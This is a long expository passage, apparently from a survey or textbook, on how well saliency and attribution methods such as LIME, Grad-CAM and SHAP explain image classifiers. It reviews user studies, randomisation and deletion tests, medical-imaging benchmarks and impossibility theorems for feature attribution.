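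Judging explanations by eye is still normal in some areas. Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, and Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* that researchers almost always judge explanation maps for these models by how plausible they look.

### Why a convincing picture can mislead

A heatmap marks only a place, so viewers supply their own explanation of why that place matters. Someone who sees a dog's head highlighted will probably think that the network recognised the face, and nothing in the picture prompts them to consider the fur or a collar instead.

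Nauta and colleagues warn that published examples may be cherry-picked, and even a little picking can make a useless method look good. In the comparison of explanation methods across eight image models, a random map's hottest point fell inside the box around the object 61% of the time. If a researcher makes ten such maps and publishes four, there is about a 95% chance that at least four of the ten hit the object, which is enough for every published example to be a success.

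Even a fairly chosen sample of explanations may be consistent with several different models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with shortcuts they had planted. In one experiment, they added a small text tag to the training photographs of one dog breed and compared a model that had learned to rely on the tag with one that had not. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to photographs of other breeds switched the prediction to the tagged breed more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

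They explained both models' predictions on tagged photographs and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The table gives the average structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and Adebayo and colleagues treat anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
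| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The two columns are nearly the same, and for the plain gradient the sound model scores higher. A viewer could not have told from a highlighted tag which model was defective. The methods did better on X-rays of hands, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the defective model and 0.46 for the sound one. Some of the similarity may also come from areas blank in both images. The four methods did not include LIME or Grad-CAM, so the exact numbers don't apply to them, but the danger of a false alarm may well apply.

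### Feeling convinced

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily explanations persuade people. Its 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, covered Grad-CAM and three types of model with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a photograph, a heatmap and the model's prediction with the class name hidden, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. Many photographs showed birds of similar species, so that most people could not judge by recognising the species.

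With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72% of the correct bird predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet photographs, which mostly show more familiar things, the figures were 71% and 55%. Participants tended to believe the model whether it was right or wrong, and the heatmaps barely helped them notice errors on birds. The study had no group without heatmaps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. It therefore can't show how much of the belief came from the heatmaps and how much from a general habit of trusting computers.

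People also valued explanations enough to give up accuracy for them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered this to 3.5 when they learned their scores.

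In a small student project, *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) trained a network to list the LEGO bricks in a photograph. They showed ten people pairs of LIME and Grad-CAM explanations and asked which one made them trust the system more. The participants chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time.

More trust was not clearly a good thing here. The network predicted whether each of 85 types of brick was present, and it was right 84.7% of the time. No photograph contained more than ten bricks, so a program that always predicted "absent" would have been right at least 88% of the time. Cian and colleagues had deliberately trained the network to err on the side of reporting bricks, which partly explains the low figure. Their participants couldn't know how good the network was, because they didn't see its predictions. The result shows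 which picture people preferred, but it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is more accurate than LIME.

### Predicting the model's output

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Kim and colleagues tested a simple form of this by showing participants four Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same photograph, each for a different class, again without the class names. Participants picked the map they thought belonged to the correct class and the one they thought belonged to the model's prediction. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

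| Participants identified | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the correct class | 71% | 26% | 51% | 30% |
| the model's prediction | 69% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

When the model misclassified a bird, participants identified the model's choice about half the time but did no better than chance at finding the correct species. The heatmaps gave them some information about what the model had chosen but almost none about whether that choice was correct. This is to be expected from an explanation of the model, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to use heatmaps to catch mistakes.

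The task is rather artificial, since software normally prints the predicted class beside the map. A harder and more useful question is whether people can predict the output for a photograph that they haven't seen explained. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes experiments on this question, including a new version of the husky and wolf test. Participants first studied examples of the model's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output on new photographs without explanations.

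According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), half of the model's predictions on the new husky and wolf photographs were right and half were wrong. A participant who recognised every animal and assumed that the model was always right would therefore score only 50%, so to do better, participants had to learn something about the model's mistakes, such as that it predicts "wolf" when there is snow. The experiments also included an uninformative explanation as a control, which Ribeiro and colleagues' study had lacked.

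Automatic scores are a poor substitute for such experiments. Researchers often score a heatmap by how well it overlaps with the object. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and participants' confidence in a prediction. They note that *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* also found automatic scores to be a poor guide to human performance.

### Making better decisions

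The most practical test of an explanation is whether people make better decisions with it than without it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw one kind of explanation. About half the participants worked on ImageNet photographs and half on dog breeds.

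Two of the explanations were Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small region that best preserves the class score. The third was a map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in any photograph. That program used no information from the classifier, so its map could not explain the classifier's decision. The fourth was a set of three similar training photographs from the predicted class.

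| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to people's accuracy on either set. However, the classifier had mislabelled two thirds of these photographs, and half of the mislabelled ones contained tiny alterations designed to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for unaltered photographs, with correctly and incorrectly labelled ones in their natural proportions. These results were more favourable to heatmaps. On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the best heatmap group. A rule that accepted every label above a certain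 confidence, with no human involved, was right 80.8% of the time.

This is some of the best evidence that heatmaps can help ordinary users, but the result for the prominent-object map weakens it. All three kinds of heatmap beat the automatic rule by about six to eight points, so a map with no information about the classifier was roughly as useful as the real explanations. Perhaps the heatmaps helped simply by drawing people's eyes to the object they had to check.

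Users' knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than the explanation method. Few people know dog breeds well, and on these images every heatmap group did worse than the automatic rule, even with natural proportions. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often mark a broad part of the dog's body without picking out the feature that separates two breeds. Learning that the classifier used the head doesn't help someone who can't tell those breeds apart. Similar training photographs raised accuracy here to 82.9%, against 81.1% for the rule, but they too lowered accuracy on the harder mix in the table.

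Expertise in machine learning did not obviously compensate. In a follow-up with 11 researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%, though with so few people this is only weak evidence.

Attributions have a better record of helping people outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which they helped people spot fake reviews, judge the sentiment of film reviews and predict from medical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The features in these tasks are words or named measurements, which people can judge directly, unlike a patch of fur in an image. But attributions gave little help in predicting house prices and sometimes made people worse at it.

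A gain in accuracy can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on language tasks in which explanations improved results because they made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This raises average accuracy when the model is usually right, but it would do harm when the model is wrong, which is when a human check is supposed to help.

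### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Many of the students in the husky study had already guessed the shortcut, but a hospital that checks a new model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues designed a user study around this difference. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess dog-breed classifiers. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

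Different participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, and a control group saw only the predictions. SmoothGrad was the only heatmap method. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a text tag, defined in advance with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

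| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the defective model, and it did so only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for finding unknown shortcuts.

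The medians are slightly more favourable to heatmaps than that conclusion suggests. People who saw SmoothGrad gave the defective model a median rating one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, whereas the control group's median was never lower for the defective model. So the heatmaps made people less enthusiastic about the defective model, but not enough to reject it. In a real approval process, a median rating of 3 might lead to further checks, or the model might go into use without them.

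TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Heatmaps don't require naming a concept first, but the viewer still has to look at the right images. A heatmap of an X-ray without a hospital tag can't mark the tag, even if the model relies on it in other X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected shortcut, and doing so for the class that the shortcut indicates.

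The visibility of the shortcut also matters. Adebayo and colleagues repeated their comparison with the ideal heatmap, using a blurred background as the shortcut instead of a tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity scores for the defective model fell from 0.65–0.81 to 0.13–0.21. The methods could not reliably mark the blur even on images that contained it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism about post-hoc explanations and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models that rely on a shortcut with explanations from models that don't, which can show that the explanations contain a usable signal. But most people checking a model have no version that doesn't use the shortcut to compare it with, so they may miss the difference even when it exists.

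These results are compatible with LIME's early successes. The students could see the snow, understood shortcuts, and saw photographs where the background didn't match the animal. In the newsgroup studies, anyone could see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Explanations seem to work well when the user can recognise a bad reason on sight, and there is much less evidence that they help when the user can't.

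### What a fair user test needs

Redesigning the husky study illustrates most of the requirements. The new study would need two classifiers, one that relies on snow and one that doesn't, because users should learn to distrust the first without losing confidence in the second. It would also need three displays: no explanation, a LIME explanation, and a map from a program that finds the prominent object without using either classifier. Participants would be randomly assigned to six groups, one for each combination of classifier and display. If LIME helps because of what it reveals about the classifier, the LIME groups should do better than the groups given either of the other displays.

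Participants would then predict the classifier's label on new photographs, half of which it had labelled wrongly. The researchers should not mention snow or hint that anything is wrong. They could still ask about trust, but report it separately. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the HIVE studies for asking people to rate several vague qualities on fine scales, since people differ widely in how they use such scales. It also objects that HIVE changed how some explanations looked and left out values that the models use. A fair test should show the explanation as users would see it in practice.

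The participants should resemble the eventual users. Crowd workers are suitable for everyday objects, but a test of software for radiologists needs radiologists. The study's report should say how many people took part and how the researchers found them. Specialists are difficult to recruit, which may be why so many studies have only two or three. For everyday tasks, cost is a weak excuse for having so few participants, since Kim and colleagues paid $70 in total for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people.

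Even a well-designed user test can't establish that an explanation is faithful. Nauta and colleagues report a common objection that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect and penalise methods that may reflect the network more accurately. The prominent-object map helped people judge a classifier even though the map had no connection with it. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness on the model itself, without relying on human judgement.

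## Testing whether the explanation follows the model

Nobody knows the true attribution for a large network's prediction, so every test of faithfulness compares the explanation with a stand-in. This may be the explanation of a deliberately broken network, the drop in output after removing the marked pixels, a cue that researchers planted, or a doctor's outline of the disease. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, since a method that fails it may need no further testing.

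### Scrambling the model

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output layer down, and recomputed the explanation after each step. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact. The networks included Inception v3 and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing.

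Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that still outlines the bird must have got the outline from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, and found a striking resemblance. This is a problem for the first user studies of Grad-CAM, because the crowd workers in them saw the guided version.

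The second test compares the explanations of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network memorised more than 95% of its shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected with shuffled labels, but Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the digits. This test requires a full training run, but scrambling the weights requires no training, so there is little excuse for skipping the weight test.

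The test's result can depend on how the tester measures similarity. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept them. By structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps from the scrambled Inception network also stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. One likely reason for the high similarity is that Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and partly blank, so two of them can look alike even when their peaks differ. A rank correlation on the coarse grid, before the software enlarges it, is probably a safer measure.

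LIME is unlikely to fail this test because it uses only the model's outputs, which change when the weights are scrambled. A pass would therefore be weak evidence in its favour.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a network with random filters still responds to it, and a network that has learned to read digits should too. Correct maps for the two networks could then look the same without any fault in the explanation method.

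They therefore designed tasks in which the right explanation depends on what the network has learned, and Guided Backpropagation passed them. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The map marked the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network.

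The objection is a good one, but the evidence for it is limited to example pictures from two methods, neither of them Grad-CAM. The objection also doesn't make Guided Backpropagation useful on ordinary photographs with one central object, where its map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. It is therefore better to run the test on images with at least two objects, only one of which is relevant.

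A method that fails on such images is not worth using, but passing proves very little. A program that coloured the pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass perfectly. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted the part of the image that the blind-zone network could not use.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays, then scrambled the final layer of each. The average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after scrambling was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for ViT-B/16, so Grad-CAM clearly passed this test. However, the same maps were nearly useless for telling correct findings from false ones.

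### Removing what the explanation marks

A stricter test checks whether the marked pixels matter. The tester removes patches in order of importance, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the class after each removal. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. The insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the highest-ranked patches first, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as averages over all N steps:

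deletion = (1/N) Σ_k P(class | image without its top k patches)

insertion = (1/N) Σ_k P(class | blank image plus the top k patches)

Low is good for deletion and high is good for insertion.

A made-up photograph has four patches: a dog's face, its body, grass and sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.4 without the face, 0.6 without the body and 0.1 without either. Removing the grass or sky does not change these probabilities. The table covers two explanations, one that ranks the patches in the order face, body, grass, sky and one that ranks them in reverse.

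| Patches removed | Face first | Sky first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion score | 0.175 | 0.625 |

The average score over every possible order is 0.4, so the first explanation is much better than chance and the second is much worse. The insertion scores give the same ranking, with 0.825 for the first explanation, 0.6 for chance and 0.375 for the second.

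The scores depend only on how the explanation ranks the patches. An explanation that gave the face a weight of 100 and the body 0.001 would get the same 0.175 as one with the same ranking and sensible weights. A claim such as "the face contributed twice as much as the body" therefore needs other evidence.

Scores from different models aren't comparable either. Suppose one model outputs 0.9 only if the face and body are both visible, and another outputs 0.9 if either one is. Both output 0.1 otherwise. The ranking with face and body on top is correct for both models, but its deletion score is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, because removing the face alone doesn't change the second model's output. Its insertion scores are 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. However, the curves distinguish these two kinds of model, which LIME's weights can't do.

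The 2016 Grad-CAM paper used a simpler removal test. It masked one patch at a time in 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting drops in the class score with the heatmap. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. The paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but a correlation of 0.254 means that the heatmap and the score drops agreed only loosely. Guided Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.261, so the removal test alone would favor it over Grad-CAM even though it fails the randomization test.

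### What takes the place of the removed pixels

Removal tests have the same problem with replacements as LIME. A scan with a third of its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the black squares themselves may cause the drop in probability. Sridhar and colleagues found that this effect can be systematic. As they blacked out more of a brain scan, their classifier became more likely to predict "healthy", even when they spared the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be. A deletion curve for "tumor" on such a model would fall whichever patches were removed first, so a bad explanation would score too well and a good one could score only a little better.

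Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement affects the deletion test. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, then ran the test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. The first two replaced the patch with black or white values far outside the scans' brightness range. The third used the scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch, so it needs no replacement.

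The table gives the deletion scores. Gradient Attention Rollout is a method for transformers that combines attention weights across layers with gradients.

| Way of removing a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.342 |
| Scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
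| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM looks no better than a random ranking when deleted patches are replaced with black, but does far better when they are removed by attention masking. Grad-CAM's score stayed between 0.323 and 0.347, and nearly all the change came from the random ranking's score. A deletion score is therefore almost meaningless unless it is compared with that of a random ranking tested with the same replacement.

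The black-patch scores are also suspiciously close to one third. If a three-class model gave the same probabilities for every scan, its average probability for the true class would be exactly one third when the classes are weighted equally. So a few black patches may have been enough to stop the network responding to the scan at all.

Other details of the test can also change the ranking. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the full curve, but Rollout did better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117). When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score rose to 0.475, close to random, so much of its advantage evidently came from being given the class to explain.

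The study covers a single task, and its classifier was right only 57% of the time. An explanation can be faithful to a mediocre classifier, but the ranking of methods may not hold for a better classifier. Attention masking also requires a transformer. For a convolutional network, the practical option is to repeat the test with two or three replacements and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

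A deletion test of a LIME explanation should replace patches with something other than their mean colour. LIME uses the mean colour by default, so a test that did the same would largely repeat the data used to produce the explanation.

Researchers can also build an explanation method to do well on the test. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce heatmaps by optimising smooth versions of the deletion and insertion scores. This is reasonable if the scores capture what matters, but a good deletion score is then no longer independent evidence that the heatmap follows the model. They had to rank whole regions and vary the grid during training, partly to prevent pixel-level shortcuts, which suggests that a heatmap can score well because the explained model reacts to odd pixel patterns.

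### Retraining after removal

One way to deal with strange test images is to train a network on images like them. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels contained information that it could not get from the rest of the image. Poolpol and colleagues recount that when ROAR's developers tried this in 2019, several attribution methods scored close to a random ranking.

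That result arises partly because ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. Suppose a classifier relies on snow at the lower left of each photograph and the explanation correctly marks it. After those pixels are removed, the new network can learn to use snow at the lower right and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the explanation as a failure, although it was right about the original network. The test measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks, which depends as much on the data as on the model.

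The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an explanation marks the exact outline of a spider, the retrained network can learn to label the spider-shaped hole "spider", and the explanation's precision keeps accuracy high.

And it is expensive. Comparing five explanation methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs, plus the runs for the random ranking.

ROAD, a successor from 2022, uses the original network without retraining it and tries to make the altered images look less strange. It fills each removed pixel using its neighbours and a little noise, so the edges of the hole are harder to detect. The result again depends on how well the filling works, and a smooth fill works better for a small patch of fur than it does for half an X-ray.

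The correction layer that Sridhar and colleagues added to their brain scan classifier falls between the two. It requires training only m² + m parameters for m classes. This may be the only form of retraining available to someone who can't retrain the model itself, perhaps because a vendor provides only the model's outputs.

### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by testing an explanation method on a model simple enough to read. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions to judge whether reviews of books and DVDs were positive, and restricted each model to at most ten words for any one review. They could then see which words each prediction used and count how many LIME found. It found more than 90% of them on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

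A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing one word from the text often doesn't change a tree's prediction, because another word leads to the same answer. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect such combinations.

This is the best direct evidence that LIME can be faithful, but the conditions were favourable. LIME could list ten words, and the models used at most ten. It drew 15,000 samples, three times the package's current default for text. The models' predictions depended only on which words were present, so deleting a word was a natural change. None of this applies to a photograph, where the superpixels may not match anything the network uses. The 90% figure also doesn't measure whether the weights had the right size or sign.

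Ribeiro and colleagues also planted false cues by adding ten artificial features to the data. Each appeared in 10% of the training reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but was equally common in both classes of the test set. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies were at least 5% apart. A simulated user, who distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, had to choose the better forest. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the word-removal method. Explanations also helped real people when they could recognise a bad feature, as the simulated user could.

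In the dog-breed study, explanations marked the planted text tag about as strongly for a model that ignored it as for one that relied on it. A fair test with images therefore needs both models and should count false alarms. The blind-zone network reverses the idea by using a region that the researchers know to be irrelevant.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions could pick out the features inside a language model that changed when a sentence was edited. They broke the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, into thousands of features and trained a small classifier to read the sentiment of film reviews from them. They then made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits: adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and deleting a sentence's only sentiment word.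 The score is the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The score was 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words, so the attributions found what was present but not what was missing. This matters whenever the absence of something is evidence, as in the LIME paper's example of a patient whose lack of fatigue counts against flu.

In the same study, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the measured effect of changing each feature was at most 0.28, and they predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. Some of that gap may arise because the methods explained the small sentiment classifier, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects on the language model's own choice between "wonderful" and "awful".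 The classifier and the language model may use the features differently.

### Comparing heatmaps with expert outlines

In medicine, the most common test compares the heatmap with a region that a specialist has outlined. The best-known benchmark for this is Saporta, Gui and colleagues' *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on several network designs, and had a separate group of radiologists mark the same X-rays to measure human performance. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

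Later studies have reused the images. Chapagai and colleagues counted how often the hottest point fell inside the outlined finding. Radiologists hit 88.8% of 520 findings, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 hit 57.5%, and Grad-CAM on the vision transformer hit 38.1%. Results also varied widely between findings. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but on X-rays from Vietnam they hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time. The heart is a large target in the middle of the image, which makes a high hit rate easier to achieve.

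These numbers don't measure faithfulness, because the radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not what the network used. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small metal "L" or "R" that marks the patient's side. In those cases, a faithful heatmap would highlight the letter and score zero, while a heatmap that highlighted the infected lung would get a perfect score and hide the network's reliance on the letter.

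The MedicalPatchNet results suggest that this is more than a theoretical worry. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. A map of the patch scores therefore shows the model's actual calculation, without a separate explanation method. The model was about as accurate as a standard network with the same components. Its maps had an average hit rate of 48.5% on the benchmark images, against 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the standard network. So even maps that show the model's actual calculation missed the outlined region about half the time. Coarse patches explain some of the misses, but others probably occurred because the model used evidence outside the outlined region.

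Researchers sometimes disregard a low overlap score. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports an average overlap of only 0.08 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and pathologists' outlines, yet it calls the match between the heatmaps and known signs of disease "compelling evidence" that the model had learned real disease patterns. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 on 912 scans. That is much better localization, but it doesn't establish that the network used the regions the heatmap marked.

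A well-placed map might still indicate that a prediction is right. Saporta and colleagues found some support for this: Grad-CAM's localization was better when the model was more confident. Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea directly on X-rays from three sites. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, then checked whether this concentration was higher for correct findings than for false ones. About half or more of the reported findings were false, so there were many errors to detect.

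At the original hospital, the heatmaps scored 0.484 for DenseNet-121 and 0.524 for the transformer, where guessing would score 0.5. A much simpler signal, the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold, scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heatmap to a detector based on the network's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. On the Vietnamese X-rays, adding the heatmap made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but with fewer in Vietnam.

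The heatmaps could be faithful and still produce this result. DenseNet-121 averages its final feature maps, so Grad-CAM's map, before its negative values are set to zero, adds up to the class score apart from a constant. A confident mistake has a high score. The evidence behind that score usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a mistake can look reasonable.

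### What the impossibility theorem covers

These tests don't rule out a better attribution method that would pass them all, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for one large family of methods. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own.

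Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature, and has two possible answers in mind, such as "it would rise" and "it would fall". The user decides between them by looking only at the attributions. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of a correct decision in the two cases, over all the models that the network could represent. The theorem states that

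sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

Two models with a single feature show why. The first outputs x. The second outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness forces every such method to give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a user can't tell from the attribution which will happen. The plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, is +1 for the first model and −1 for the second, which is the correct direction in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish, provided that the models' outputs can be varied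 freely away from the input, as they can in neural networks of a reasonable size.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all possible models, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature.

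The theorem doesn't apply to LIME or Grad-CAM because neither is complete, as the five-superpixel and four-cell examples showed. Grad-CAM also assigns its values to cells of an internal grid, not to input features. Being outside the theorem's scope doesn't guarantee that either method is good. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

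Bilodeau and colleagues included LIME in their experiments but not Grad-CAM. LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, as did plain gradients. Every method was near chance on images. The image result is weak evidence against LIME as most people use it, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, added noise instead of hiding superpixels, and drew only 100 samples. A handwritten digit in their data has 784 pixels, so the surrogate had nearly eight times as many coefficients as samples.

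*The Attribution Impossibility*, the 2026 proof about correlated features, starts from the Rashomon property, which means roughly that equally good models can rank the same features differently. Its core argument is four lines long and has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. The result limits what a single ranking can do across equally good models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even when there is only one model to explain.

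Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and querying the model directly. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Suppose the question is whether changes of up to 5% in some features can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features that may act in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the test needs roughly 20,000 trials. But someone who suspects a watermark rarely needs to vary its pixels independently. They can erase the whole mark from some X-rays, paste it onto others, and count how many predictions change.

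## Reviewing explanations one at a time in a large dataset

A computer can produce 50,000 Grad-CAM heatmaps in minutes and 50,000 LIME explanations in a few days. One person would need several weeks to look at them all. Most reviewers therefore look at a sample, but even a sample of 100 can easily miss a shortcut that affects hundreds of images.

### Computing cost and reading cost

LIME runs the model on 1,000 samples per image by default, so explaining 50,000 images takes 50 million runs. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass for each image. The table converts published timings into totals. The networks and hardware differ from row to row, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

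| Task | Time per image | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| LIME in 2016 | about 10 minutes | 347 days |
| LIME in 2026 | 4.4 seconds | 62 hours |
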